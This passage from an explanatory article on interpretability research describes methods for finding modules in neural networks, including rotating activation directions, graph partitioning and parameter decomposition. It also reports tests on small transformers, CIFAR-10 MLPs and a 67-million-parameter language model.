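1. In each layer, find the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most (the principal components), drop those that hardly vary, and rescale the others to vary equally.
2. Working backwards from the output, measure how small changes along each direction affect the next layer. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and drop directions that have almost none.
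3. Build a graph in which the nodes are the new directions and each edge measures how much one direction contributes to another in the next layer, averaged over the data.

The researchers then searched this graph for the partition with the highest Q. The edges depend on data as well as weights, but they follow the computation from layer to layer, which Saha and colleagues' maps do not.

The method partly worked on small networks. The researchers tested it on five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks solve the task with waves of several frequencies, so the expected modules were groups of directions that handle different frequencies. In one network, the partition mostly separated these frequencies, but the researchers had selected that network as the simplest of the five and adjusted a setting of the search. The modules in the other four were less clear, and the researchers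 concluded that the search was unreliable.

In five small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method always needed fewer edges than the principal components did. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, so the network uses it to make that distinction.

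In GPT-2 small, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, the connections remained fairly dense, and the researchers found no evidence of modules. They suspect their central assumption was wrong. The method allows at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions, so it cannot capture superposition. The result is therefore weak evidence against modules in language models, but it shows that rotating the axes is not enough to reveal them.

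### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition drops that limit by dividing the weights themselves into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

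The rotated six-neuron network shows what such parts look like. Its first weight matrix is the sum of two:

| Part | Weights from x₁ to h₁ and h₂ | Weights from x₂ to h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 |
| Second part | 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |

Both parts use both middle neurons, so no partition of neurons can separate them. But removing the first part doesn't change the output when x₁ is zero, and the same is true of the second part when x₂ is zero. Parts can also outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix, so the method can in principle handle superposition.

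The researchers tested the 2025 method on toy models and acknowledged that it would be difficult to scale up. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) considered it impractical because it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings, and they replaced it with a more scalable version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The latest successor, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is the first to be applied to a full language model.

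It divides each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. Wholly or partly removing any combination of subcomponents with an estimate of 0 should leave the output unchanged. If only some combinations were required to pass, two subcomponents that cancel each other out could both look unnecessary, because removing both changes nothing even though removing either alone does. Checking every combination is impossible, so the 2025 version tried random ones. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to reduce that change.

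The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average position in a text needed 205. Doubling or quadrupling the number available did not increase the number in use. This suggests that the method doesn't produce ever narrower parts just because more are available, a common fault of methods that decompose activations.

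The parts often had recognizable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions. They also spanned multiple attention heads. One pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent words in several heads of the same layer, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention. Heads may therefore be imperfect units for dividing a transformer into communities, for the same reason as neurons.

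However, the decomposition is far from a complete account of the model. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gave the same prediction error as the original model had after about 12 percent of its training computation. The decomposition also had limited resistance to harmful combinations, since the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for one and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable, but these figures mean that parts marked as unimportant can still matter a great deal in unusual combinations.

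A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This is a forecast, because the largest published test is on a model smaller than GPT-2 small. The method also has not yet settled whether networks have modules. A subcomponent that reads and writes a single direction is usually too small to be a module, so the subcomponents still have to be grouped. The 2026 paper includes a way to do this, but the researchers rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable alone. The training also rewards sparse use of subcomponents, so sparse use is less surprising than it would be in a decomposition chosen for other reasons.

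### What remains of neuron-level clusterability

If neurons are the wrong unit to group, that weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. The weak clustering of ordinarily trained models would no longer be good evidence that their computations are entangled, because separable computations can share neurons. But a network that is more clusterable than copies of it with shuffled weights still has unevenly arranged weights, and the network still depends on a group of neurons that passes an ablation test.

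The objection is also more serious for some parts of a network than for others. The neurons of an MLP are not arbitrary axes, because each applies its nonlinear function separately, so rotating their activations would generally change what the network computes. This may lead training to align functions with neurons, as happened in the softplus networks. It did not happen in the tanh networks, although tanh also acts on each neuron separately, possibly because tanh is almost linear for small inputs and mixing signals there does little harm. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no such function attached to them, so the objection applies most strongly to clusterability scores that use them as nodes.

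Grouping neurons also has practical advantages. It needs no data or list of functions, the resulting groups are easy to switch off, and the results are easy to compare with those from networks with shuffled weights. Grouping directions instead requires repeating the whole search for axes on random networks to learn how much structure the search itself creates.

Neuron-level scores are most useful when training is meant to give each function its own neurons. Noise that grows with activity can separate functions in this way in small networks, and a low n-cut then shows that the functions no longer share neurons. In other networks, it would be more informative to score the same layers twice, once with neurons as nodes and once with learned directions, and compare each score with those of random networks treated in the same way.
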